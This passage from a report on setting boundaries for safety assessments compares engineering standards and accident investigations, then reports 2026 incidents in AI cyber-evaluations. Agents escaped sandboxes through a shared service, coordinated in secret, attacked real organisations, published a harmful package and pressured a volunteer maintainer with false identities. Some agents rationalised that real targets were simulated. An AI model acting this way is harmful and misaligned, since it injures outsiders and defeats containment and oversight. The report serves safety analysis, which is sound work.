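Adding a safety device also calls for reassessing the whole system. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft. Its designers had to consider that TCAS might itself cause a near collision, lead a pilot to lose control, or interfere with advice from ground controllers. If the payroll company adds a second AI model to monitor the first, it would likewise need to reassess the whole system, including any problems the second model might cause.

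### Factors a developer declines to control

A developer that wants an easy assessment could use Leveson's rule to exclude its customers' prompts, its users' habits and the tools that others attach to its model, by claiming that it does not control them.

Leveson's wording rules out the crudest version of this. Designers are responsible for any factor over which they can have "some control", whether or not they choose to exercise it. The payroll company can't stop a stranger from writing a malicious bug report, but it can decide whether the agent reads strangers' reports while holding a database password, so that combination belongs inside the boundary. Designers must also meet the safety requirements passed down by the designers of the larger system. Elsewhere in the book, Leveson criticises engineers who "draw convenient boundaries around the technical components" and neglect the people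 who use them.

The objection still has some force because a developer's own decisions affect what it can control. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over output filters and account bans. The assessor therefore has to apply the rule before the developer gives up control, and treat publication as one of the design decisions under review.

Leveson's rule also doesn't specify how much a designer must spend before a factor counts as uncontrollable. The payroll company could have three people review every change, or could switch off the agent's internet access altogether, and both measures are within its control. British nuclear operators do have a threshold, because they must show that they have reduced risks as low as is reasonably practicable. What counts as reasonably practicable is open to dispute, but the operator has to justify its judgment openly.

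Passing requirements down also depends on someone designing the larger system. A train builder can tell its door supplier what the train needs, but nobody designs all the products that will use a general-purpose model, so the model's developer may receive no such requirements. Governments can partly fill this gap. For example, the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including a nuclear yield from a weapon involved in an accident. A producer can't exclude that hazard by drawing its boundary elsewhere.

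European railways divide the responsibility differently. According to the EU's rail agency, in ERA's *Presentation on clarification note on safe integration* (2022), every actor is responsible for assessing the risks of its own part and for integrating that part safely into the railway. ERA's *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022) lists what this involves when someone adds or changes an element:

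- the element fits technically with the parts around it;
- its design is safe and does what it should;
- the responsible parties have dealt with the effects of people and organisations on its operation and maintenance, where these apply;
- its introduction has no unacceptable effect on the safety of the resulting system.

The last condition answers most of the objection to Leveson's rule, because a supplier may draw a narrow boundary around its own work but must still examine how that work affects the railway. Someone assessing an AI system could similarly ask a developer that excludes a factor to name the party that controls it and show that this party has the information it needs, as the chemical plant's designers do for the emergency services. If the developer can't name anyone, the assessor knows that nobody is managing that factor.

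### Items and their interfaces in road vehicles

Car manufacturers follow ISO 26262, an international standard on the safety of vehicle electronics. They begin by defining an "item", which is one or more systems that carry out a vehicle function, such as the airbag. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, also starts its analyses by defining the item, then identifies hazards and sets safety goals. A mistake in the item's boundary can therefore affect all the later work.

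According to a practitioner's guide, *ISO 26262 Part 3.5* (2018), an item definition lists the item's parts and also records how engineers assume its behaviour affects the vehicle, what other items require from it and what it requires from them. Recording requirements in both directions would have helped the payroll company in the earlier data leak. The rest of the product required outgoing web requests to be checked, but the filter's specification covered only changed code. If the engineers had compared the two lists, they would have seen the gap before running a test.

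The guideline to the standard's first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), uses an airbag system to show how the work proceeds from the item. One hazard is that the bag inflates without a crash, so the matching safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. Engineers then decide that two separate means of detecting a crash must agree. In the final design, two accelerometers pointing in different directions control two firing circuits, and the bag inflates only if both circuits close.

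The driver is not part of the item but still affects the assessment. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether they could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. If engineers assume most drivers could brake in time, the level may fall, and the standard requires less evidence about the electronics. An overoptimistic assumption about a person outside the boundary can therefore weaken the testing of the parts inside it. The payroll company would make the same mistake if it tested its filter lightly because it expected the reviewer to catch whatever got through.

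Suppliers make many of an item's parts, and an assessor can examine their work at their sites. But ISO treats this as a partial assessment that contributes to a later one, because judging whether an item is safe "is only possible at the item level". The vehicle manufacturer normally appoints the people who make that final judgement. A written contract between customer and supplier, called a development interface agreement, sets out which documents each side will provide and who will review them. Suppliers must also consider whether their safety measures could create new hazards in the vehicle.

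ISO 26262 limits its scope by cause as well as by component, covering only hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition, added trucks, buses and motorcycles but kept this limit. Fire and toxic substances count only if a malfunction directly causes them. The 2012 guideline also excludes nominal performance, such as how well cruise control works when nothing is broken. The same limit would exclude many failures of AI products, such as a model obeying a hidden instruction, which is not a malfunction.

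Carmakers therefore use other standards alongside ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates how much charge a battery holds, explains how they fit together. ISO 21448 applies to systems with complex sensors. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models and the AI system that contains them, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete item and the parts that are not AI models. A conventional program that prepares data for the model falls under ISO 26262 even though it is inside the AI system. A single function may therefore have several overlapping boundaries, and someone has to check that every hazard is covered by at least one of the standards.

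### Parts made for an unknown vehicle

A chip maker may develop a product before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262 allows this through the "safety element out of context", a component developed without a definition of the item it will join. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier replaces the missing information with justified assumptions about safety goals, the surrounding design and operating conditions. The supplier derives the component's safety requirements from these assumptions and bases its design, analyses and validation on them.

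The integrator, the firm that builds the component into a vehicle, then has to confirm that each assumption holds in that vehicle. If the chip maker assumed that another part would cut the power within a tenth of a second (an invented figure), the integrator must find that part and check its speed. If the assumption is false, either the chip maker or the integrator has to change its design and work out what else the change affects.

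This can be difficult even with well-understood parts. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes the problems of applying the method across a supply chain from chip makers to vehicle manufacturers. A speaker's abstract in IQPC's *Conference Day 1* notes that suppliers sometimes keep the scope of an element vague for flexibility. The integrator then has to work out what the element handles, which of its assumptions another element already meets, and what remains to be done.

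Written assumptions can also conflict. Cassano and colleagues (2015) argue that engineers cannot simply combine safety documents, because the context or assumptions in one may undermine a claim in another. A model supplier might assume that the payroll company logs every prompt to detect abuse, while a database supplier assumes that nobody copies payroll records out of the database. Each assumption is reasonable, but the company cannot meet both if its prompts contain payroll records.

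The element out of context suits a general-purpose model only partly. A firm that makes a brake controller doesn't know which car it will go in, but it knows the controller will slow a vehicle down, so it can guess the safety goals fairly well. A language model might fix payroll software, tutor a child or answer questions about medicines. These uses can lead to different losses, so no single set of assumed safety goals covers them all. The supplier could instead write its assumptions for one use, such as a coding agent that works in a sealed container and submits every change to a person. A buyer with a different product would then know that the evidence does not apply.

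Specification is harder still. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the standard assumes engineers can trace a component's behaviour back to its design and requirements. Developers use machine learning for tasks whose requirements they can't write out completely, such as recognising pedestrians. The paper suggests accepting partial specifications for these tasks. For example, a rule can discard anything the software has labelled a pedestrian if it is taller than nine feet. The payroll company could similarly block any outgoing text that contains an account number, but such rules cover only the failures that someone has thought of.

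The buyer must also be able to check the supplier's assumptions, some of which are much easier to check than others. The payroll company can inspect its prompts for passwords, but it has no obvious way to confirm that its bug reports resemble the text on which the supplier tested the model. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls for checking whether the manufacturer has considered every relevant aspect of the product's use and whether the supplier has considered how its component will be integrated. The paper also notes that ISO 26262 does not deal adequately with functions that depend on detailed awareness of a situation, because the standard's developers expected safety functions to be fairly simple.

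For a general-purpose model, the method therefore works best for technical conditions, such as the named version, the permitted tools and the contents of the prompt. It works much less well for claims about the model's behavior in settings the supplier never tested. Bargaining power also matters. A large carmaker can ask a supplier to redesign a part, but a payroll company can rarely get a leading AI developer to retrain a model, so the company will usually have to change its own product or stop using that model.

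### Product and agency boundaries in information security

Carmakers also define an item for cybersecurity. itemis' *Item Definition* explains that the ISO/SAE 21434 standard requires them to record the item's boundary, functions and preliminary architecture. They describe the boundary through the item's interfaces to other items in the vehicle and to systems outside the vehicle. In other areas of information security, vendors draw boundaries around the products they want certified, and government agencies around the computer systems they operate.

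The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. The certified object, called the target of evaluation, may be a whole product or only part of one. The vendor writes a document called the security target, which describes this object, the threats it must resist and the vendor's assumptions about its surroundings. An independent laboratory then evaluates the object, accepting the assumptions about its surroundings without testing them. The vendor may not assume anything about the object itself, because every claim about it is open to evaluation.

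Where the line is drawn therefore determines whether a statement gets tested. If the payroll company included the permission checks in its target, a laboratory would try to get past them. If it left them out, it could list "permission checks work correctly" as an assumption, and the laboratory would accept that without testing it. The same product could then get a certificate more easily without being any safer. A buyer would have to read the assumptions in the security target to notice the difference, because the certificate alone wouldn't show it.

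Two features of the scheme limit this kind of manoeuvre. The evaluation method forbids a vendor from misleadingly using a product's full name for the target when the laboratory has evaluated only a small part of the product. Groups of buyers, often government agencies, can publish a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product and the assumptions a vendor may make. A vendor claiming to conform can't leave out a difficult function that the profile covers. AI buyers could publish a similar document for coding agents that requires the target to include the permission checks.

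Administrators are usually outside the target, and security targets often include the assumption that they are trained and trustworthy. A certificate covers a named version in a stated configuration. After a minor change, the vendor can ask the certifying body to extend the certificate based on a short report, but a major change requires a new evaluation. This arrangement would work less well for AI models that are replaced often, since a new set of parameters would be hard to classify as a minor change.

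US federal agencies draw a boundary around each information system they operate. Before an agency uses a system, a senior manager called the authorizing official must accept the remaining risk on its behalf. Under the Risk Management Framework, published by the standards institute NIST, the authorization boundary includes all the components that this official authorises and excludes connected systems that are authorised separately. The official sets the boundary with advice from the system's owner, and they consider who manages and pays for the components and how the components connect. This is close to Leveson's rule, except that the boundary depends on an organisation's authority rather than a designer's control.

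When an agency rents computers from a cloud company, the company guards the buildings and maintains the machines. NIST calls these safeguards inherited controls, because the agency's system benefits from them while another party operates them and has them assessed. The agency and the company share responsibility for other controls. For example, the company may provide the login system while the agency decides who gets an account. A federal programme, FedRAMP, lets many agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service, but each agency's official still has to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable.

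An agency that used the payroll agent with a model running on the supplier's servers could inherit the physical protection of those servers and the encryption of stored text, but not resistance to instructions hidden in bug reports, because that depends partly on the agency's own prompts, tools and permissions. A list of inherited controls would show which protections the agency has to provide itself. The agency would have to add the model's behaviour to the list, since conventional security controls were not written to cover it.

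Security boundaries also reflect a particular aim. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. An analyst concerned only with security would ask how a stranger might steal the payroll data, while one concerned with safety would also ask whether the agent might damage a public software library during an ordinary repair. The library's maintainers own nothing inside the agency's authorization boundary and might not appear in its security documents. Khlaaf suggests including security threats within a broader safety assessment, because an attack can be one cause of harm.

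After authorisation, the agency keeps monitoring the system, and the official may make a new decision if it changes significantly. But the agency's own records would not show an unannounced change to the supplier's model.

### The nuclear regulator's commissioned report

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to study how nuclear sites could use AI safely. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is advice to the regulator, so it does not bind operators. It uses a much wider boundary than the security schemes.

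The consultancy Adelard analyses the "AI-modulated system", meaning the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology whose behaviour an AI component influences. Adelard avoids the more common term "AI-enabled" because it suggests that the AI is beneficial before anyone has shown this. Its analysis includes the development process because the training data and learning method largely determine what the model does.

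They chose a wide boundary because they doubt that anyone can justify a narrow one. Engineers cannot fully specify how a trained model should behave, and testing can cover only a small part of what it might encounter. Adelard considers it infeasible at present to make an AI component as reliable as conventional software. Any argument for using AI in a nuclear plant must therefore be mainly about the system around it. That argument would have to show that the operator has identified and addressed the hazards, and that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as is reasonably practicable. In some cases, the AI may remove more risk than it adds.

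The report lists the elements that an operator should consider, in these groups:

| Group | Examples from Adelard's lists | Counterpart in the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall system | Requirements, AI provider, cloud services, people who accept the system into use, safety case | Model supplier, release rules |
| Design | Training data, designers, analysis of tasks and roles, people who check the work | The supplier's training, the company's decision on what the reviewer does |
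| Operation | Model, monitoring, connected IT systems, people who enter data, operators, physical environment, affected people | Scaffold, filter, database, reviewer, employees whose data could leak |
| Outside influences | External governance, regulation, ethical frameworks, public stakeholders | Privacy law, customers' trade unions |
| Interfaces with people | Speech, text and graphical displays, along with instructions, procedures and logs | The review screen and the agent's summary of its changes |

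The first three groups contain 29 different elements, and only four are listed as external. The physical surroundings and the people who might be harmed are inside the system. Leveson, by contrast, placed the residents near a chemical plant outside the system boundary so that the designers could concentrate on preventing a release. Adelard's approach makes it harder to forget an affected group, but an operator that used it alone would see less clearly which party must prevent what, because hazards, harm and victims are all in the same system.

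Adelard partly anticipates this problem. It describes its diagram as a common starting point that leaves out the relationships between the elements, and it expects each organisation to work these out for its own system. The lists are therefore more useful for checking for omissions than for setting the final boundary. An operator could go through all the elements first and then use Leveson's rule to assign each hazard to someone who can control it.

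Adelard places operators inside the boundary but does not treat their presence alone as a safeguard. A supervisor helps only if they can tell when to intervene and then bring the system to a safe state in time. The safety driver of an autonomous car, for example, has to notice dangerous driving while there is still time to stop. Adelard also warns that organisations sometimes include a person mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong, even though that person may be unable to recognise or explain the AI's errors.

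This problem arises even when the AI only provides information. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. At the lowest level, an operator may notice a mistake when combining the AI's output with other sources. But if the organisation introduced the AI to work faster or to employ less experienced staff, operators will have less time or knowledge to find the mistake. An assessor who assumes that operators are as skilled as the old workforce would overestimate the safety of the new system.

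For most of the report, Adelard assumes that the model stops learning before anyone uses it. If it kept learning, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. The payroll agent, with its saved notes, falls somewhere between a fixed model and one that keeps learning. Adelard also expects that ordinary commercial software will increasingly contain code written by language models. A plant could therefore depend on an AI system's work even if none of its equipment runs a model, which is a good reason to keep the development process inside the boundary.

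### Stating the conditions instead of the parts

All these boundaries separate components or people. Khlaaf proposes adding a boundary around the conditions of use, an idea borrowed from automated driving. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work properly. Evidence that an automated car is safe on a motorway in clear weather does not show that it is safe on city streets or in a storm, so its developer has to state where and when the evidence applies.

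Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack such a description and have too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate their risks as a whole. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended application of a model. Even when two applications share a risk, its source and consequences may differ.

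The proposed description has five main categories:

- the application, such as law, health or finance;
- users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
- the routes through which harm could arise, such as data, the model, the software and its interfaces;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and religion;
- assets, including data, money and computing equipment.

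Khlaaf adopts a finer division of human involvement from other researchers. A person in the loop may be there to correct errors, to justify a decision, to slow the process down or to take responsibility. In the payroll example, managers might say that the reviewer prevents errors when the reviewer is really there so that someone can be held responsible for each approval. An assessor who records only that "a human reviews the output" would miss the difference.

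Khlaaf uses these categories to find hazards, and asks assessors to go through all of them, even those that don't at first appear risky. Several describe who or what might be harmed rather than the conditions under which the product works. A user couldn't tell from a list of assets when to switch the agent off. To set an operating limit, the payroll company would have to write conditions it can check. It could state that the agent accepts bug reports only from employees, has no connection to the live database, and submits no more than 20 changes a day to each reviewer. The scaffold could enforce all three and stop the agent when one no longer held.

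Khlaaf's proposal would work well for a product with a known purpose, but less well against misuse, because a criminal does not stay within the conditions a developer has stated. Developers that adopt it would therefore still need to run the tests without safeguards described earlier.

### Who decides, and when the decision lapses

The table compares the different practices. Adelard's and Khlaaf's entries describe recommendations, while the others describe established methods or rules.

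| Field or proposal | Who draws the line | What assessors record at interfaces | Are operators inside? | What forces reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson's system safety | The designer, around what the designer can control | Safety requirements passed down, information passed to others | In the larger analysis, yes | New components, combined systems, changes in people or organisations |
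| Road vehicles, ISO 26262 | The firm responsible for the item, usually the vehicle manufacturer | What each item needs from the others; assumptions of use for elements out of context | No, but drivers' assumed ability affects the rating | A change to the item or its elements that affects safety |
| European rail | Each actor, for its own part | Technical fit and effects on the resulting system | Their effects count where relevant | Any new or modified element |
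| Common Criteria | The vendor, sometimes limited by a protection profile | Assumptions about the surroundings, which the laboratory does not test | Usually no | A major change to the certified version |
| US federal systems | The authorizing official, with the system's owner | Connections, inherited controls and shared duties | They have duties, but the boundary encloses technical components | A significant change, or a problem found through monitoring |
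| Adelard's nuclear report | The organisation that develops or adopts the system | Flows of information, decisions and possible mismatches | Yes | Continued learning and changed conditions of use cast doubt on earlier evidence |
| Khlaaf's proposal | The developer or deployer, for each application | How users and other systems interact with the product | Yes, with a stated role | A new application |

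In most of these fields, the party whose work is being assessed writes the first draft of the boundary. The fields differ more in how others can check it afterwards. A vehicle manufacturer can reject a supplier's assumptions, and an authorizing official can refuse to accept a risk. The payroll company's customers have no comparable power unless they write it into their contracts.

*Defining system scope*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, warns that assessors will not consider anything outside the definition of the system, and that responsibility for it lies elsewhere. The centre thinks a clear scope is especially important when several machines share a task or when people and machines interact. It says assessors also have to decide whether to treat interacting systems separately or as one larger system.

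On a European railway, "elsewhere" usually means another company that is legally required to assess its own part. For the payroll agent, it could mean a model supplier that has never seen the product or a volunteer maintainer who doesn't know the agent exists. The centre's page lists its practical guidance on drawing the boundary as "To be determined".

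## Accidents and incidents in which the assumed boundary was wrong

After an accident, investigators draw their own boundary, usually a wide one, and look inside it for everything that contributed. Comparing this boundary with the original assessors' boundary shows what the assessors left out or took for granted. Public investigators have done this for rockets, airliners and test cars. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute had to do it for their own safety tests.

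### A rocket part that had worked before

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path less than a minute into its flight, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency appointed an inquiry board chaired by Lions. Its report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and direction for the main computer. Engineers had taken this system almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

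Part of the unit's software aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked. While the alignment software ran, it converted a number that depended on horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had found seven conversions that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because protection used computing time and those values stayed well within range on Ariane 4.

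Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed overflowed in the active inertial reference unit, and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down moments earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's error output as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

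The assessors had left out the rocket's trajectory. The project partners had agreed not to include it in the unit's specification, so nobody compared the unit's limits with the planned flight. When engineers simulated whole flights, they used software that imitated the units, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. Nobody checked whether what car makers would call the unit's "assumption of use", which came from Ariane 4, held for Ariane 5.

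The board concluded that specification and design errors in the unit's software had caused the failure, and that the project's reviews and tests had not adequately analysed either the unit or the complete flight control system. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists, among other remedies, a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, where engineers would run the complete system on realistic data before every mission. Furniss, writing for *Flight International*, put the cost of all the new measures at up to $320 million.

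*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) disputed that the software was to blame. Le Lann used the board's account of the events to argue that the faults lay earlier, in how engineers had established what the rocket and its surroundings required of the onboard computers. The two explanations lead to different repairs. A programmer can quickly protect three more conversions, but this would not prevent a similar failure in the next reused part whose old limits nobody wrote down.

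### How pilots were expected to respond

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the movement, pull against it, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. The engineers therefore rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

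On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS.

In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause MCAS to move it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while several alarms indicated different problems. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response. It recommended that assessments of pilots' responses include all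 the alerts a failure could produce.

Boeing included pilots in its tests, but its boundary left out the connection between one sensor and the other instruments that used its readings. An assessor who checked only whether the tests included people would have missed this.

The assumption about pilots was also sometimes correct. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, regained control and landed. A few successful trials would therefore not have shown that the assumption was safe to rely on. Indonesia's investigators drew a wider boundary than the NTSB and listed nine contributing factors, including incomplete notes about the previous day's trouble and a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

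In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an essay comparing past disasters with current AI practice, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. They say Boeing argued to regulators that the function's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. If so, Boeing relied on evidence from one aircraft for another, much as the Ariane engineers had with their rockets.

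### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving.

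Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with whatever the software could not handle. That evening the driver was looking at a phone. In November 2019, the NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had also assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about complacency, and it attributed these failings to the company's poor safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight.

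The software's assumptions of use included an alert driver, and Uber's staffing and supervision determined whether the driver would be alert. A boundary around only the car and its driver would have excluded the company decisions that made the driver's failure more likely.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues treat the driver as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The NTSB's findings only partly support them, because the agency held the company responsible for much of what went wrong but named the driver's inattention first.

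### Hazards that somebody had already noticed

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that no score like AUC can establish safety. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model sorts one kind of case from another. The paper's definition of an "AI system" is broader than any discussed earlier and includes the developer's incentives, its purchasing practices and "political-economic forces".

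Their main claim is that the disasters they discuss were not freak accidents, because somebody usually knew about the hazard beforehand and the organisation did not act. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that its booster seals might fail in the cold. Managers at the contractor and NASA launched anyway. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test which showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. In both cases the hazard was already inside the boundary of somebody's analysis. A wider analysis would not have helped unless the people who did it could also have stopped the launch or changed the bank's investments.

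A boundary can also serve the interests of whoever draws it. Until the 1960s, the American car industry promoted safety through "engineering, education and enforcement". Education and enforcement were aimed at drivers, and engineering meant road design. Kroll and colleagues observe that this covered only things the car makers did not control, which is the reverse of Leveson's rule. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the source of Kroll and colleagues' title, Ralph Nader argued for including the car. He drew attention to the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the vehicle. Seat belts now make that collision less deadly.

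One of the less well supported historical claims is that investigators of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident found no departure from procedure by the operators. International nuclear experts disagreed among themselves about this. Their first report, in 1986, mainly blamed operators for breaking rules. Their second, in 1992, put more weight on the reactor's design and on weak safety practices throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. By then the experts had more information and had widened their analysis.

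The broad definition also sets no limit on what an assessor includes. Kroll and colleagues accept that the boundary between a system and its environment is often "fungible", meaning that one boundary can replace another. They warn against relying too heavily on a formal analysis of the wider system, because the more detailed the analysis is, the more easily people mistake a good result for proof of safety.

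### AI agents that reached outside their tests

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked computers belonging to outsiders. The tests were meant to measure how well the agents could break into systems, so the testers had removed some of the usual safeguards. In each case, the test environment either failed to keep the agents away from real targets or was never designed to do so. The table compares the tests.

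| Test | Access to the internet | Outsiders affected | How the testers found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests, July | Blocked, apart from a shared internal service | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and a customer of the cloud company Modal | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models, from April | Open by mistake | Three organisations | Anthropic's search of old test records, begun on 23 July |
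| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's and Meta's models | Open by mistake | The owner of a real website in OpenAI's case, an unnamed third party in Meta's | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; Meta disclosed its case on 5 August |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests, 25–28 July | Open on purpose | People who maintain and use public software | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case. The company had cut the test machines off from the internet but let them fetch software from an internal service with some internet access. The agents reached the internet through this service, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had tested the sandbox itself, but the agents used flaws in the service that were unknown at the time.

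The service also connected the agents to one another. OpenAI had meant most of them to work separately, but they used the service to leave messages, share what they found and divide up the work. An assessment of one agent in one container could not have measured what a group of them could do together. The tasks also contributed, because agents that could not find a solution looked for one elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in these messages were among those 198.

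The tests also ran without OpenAI's production safeguards and the programs it normally uses to monitor models' written reasoning. In a test built after the incident, using ChatGPT's software and system prompt reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI improved its monitor during the investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitors it had in early July may not have given the same warning.

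There was also an organisational gap. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and let the tests resume.

### An assumption shared by two companies

The next cases concern Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew this until Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

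In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the website's owner and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, one of them at a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model searched about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. The two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing.

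The mistaken assumption was about the interface between two companies. Anthropic wrote "no internet access" into the prompt and Irregular ran the machines, but neither verified that the statement was true. ERA's rule for railways requires each party to assess its own part and that part's safe integration with the rest, which would have required both companies to check.

The open connection only partly explains what followed. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real and carried on, reasoning in two of them that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet was not real. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but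 acknowledges that the distinction isn't sharp. An assessor needs to know about both the open connection and the models' behaviour. Closing the connection would have protected the three organisations, but Opus 4.7 might still ignore evidence that contradicts a later user's mistaken description of its surroundings.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, deals mainly with how an invented company came to share its name with a real one. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company does not exist, but this time they missed a little-known website. Irregular stresses that the instructions told each model where to find its target inside the simulated network, while Anthropic stresses that they set no limits on where Claude could look. Both statements can be true, and each company emphasizes the one that reflects less badly on its own part of the work.

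The same scenario affected several of Irregular's customers. OpenAI (2026) reports, in an account of outside tests, that one of its models also mistook a real website for the invented target, and found and used credentials for it. Meta blamed its own case on a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that its model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, did not accept the misconfiguration as a full explanation. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, she questioned the company's own containment, monitoring and process for authorising tests with fewer safeguards.

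### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

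In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

The outsiders in this assessment were the people who could receive an agent's messages and code. AISI had defined its target as a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. It gave no rules for using the internet. The volunteer, who had never agreed to the role, then served as a safeguard that AISI had neither tested nor counted.

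AISI had considered the danger of open access with earlier models and judged it acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same boundary may have been reasonable when AISI first drew it and wrong later. Richard and colleagues described a similar problem with agents that keep memory, but AISI's problem came from testing newer models under an old decision.

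Most of the actions in the ten runs belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs should not be counted as ten independent failures. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. AISI has since studied similar behaviour in simulations, which expose no one to it. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

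### The limits of case reports

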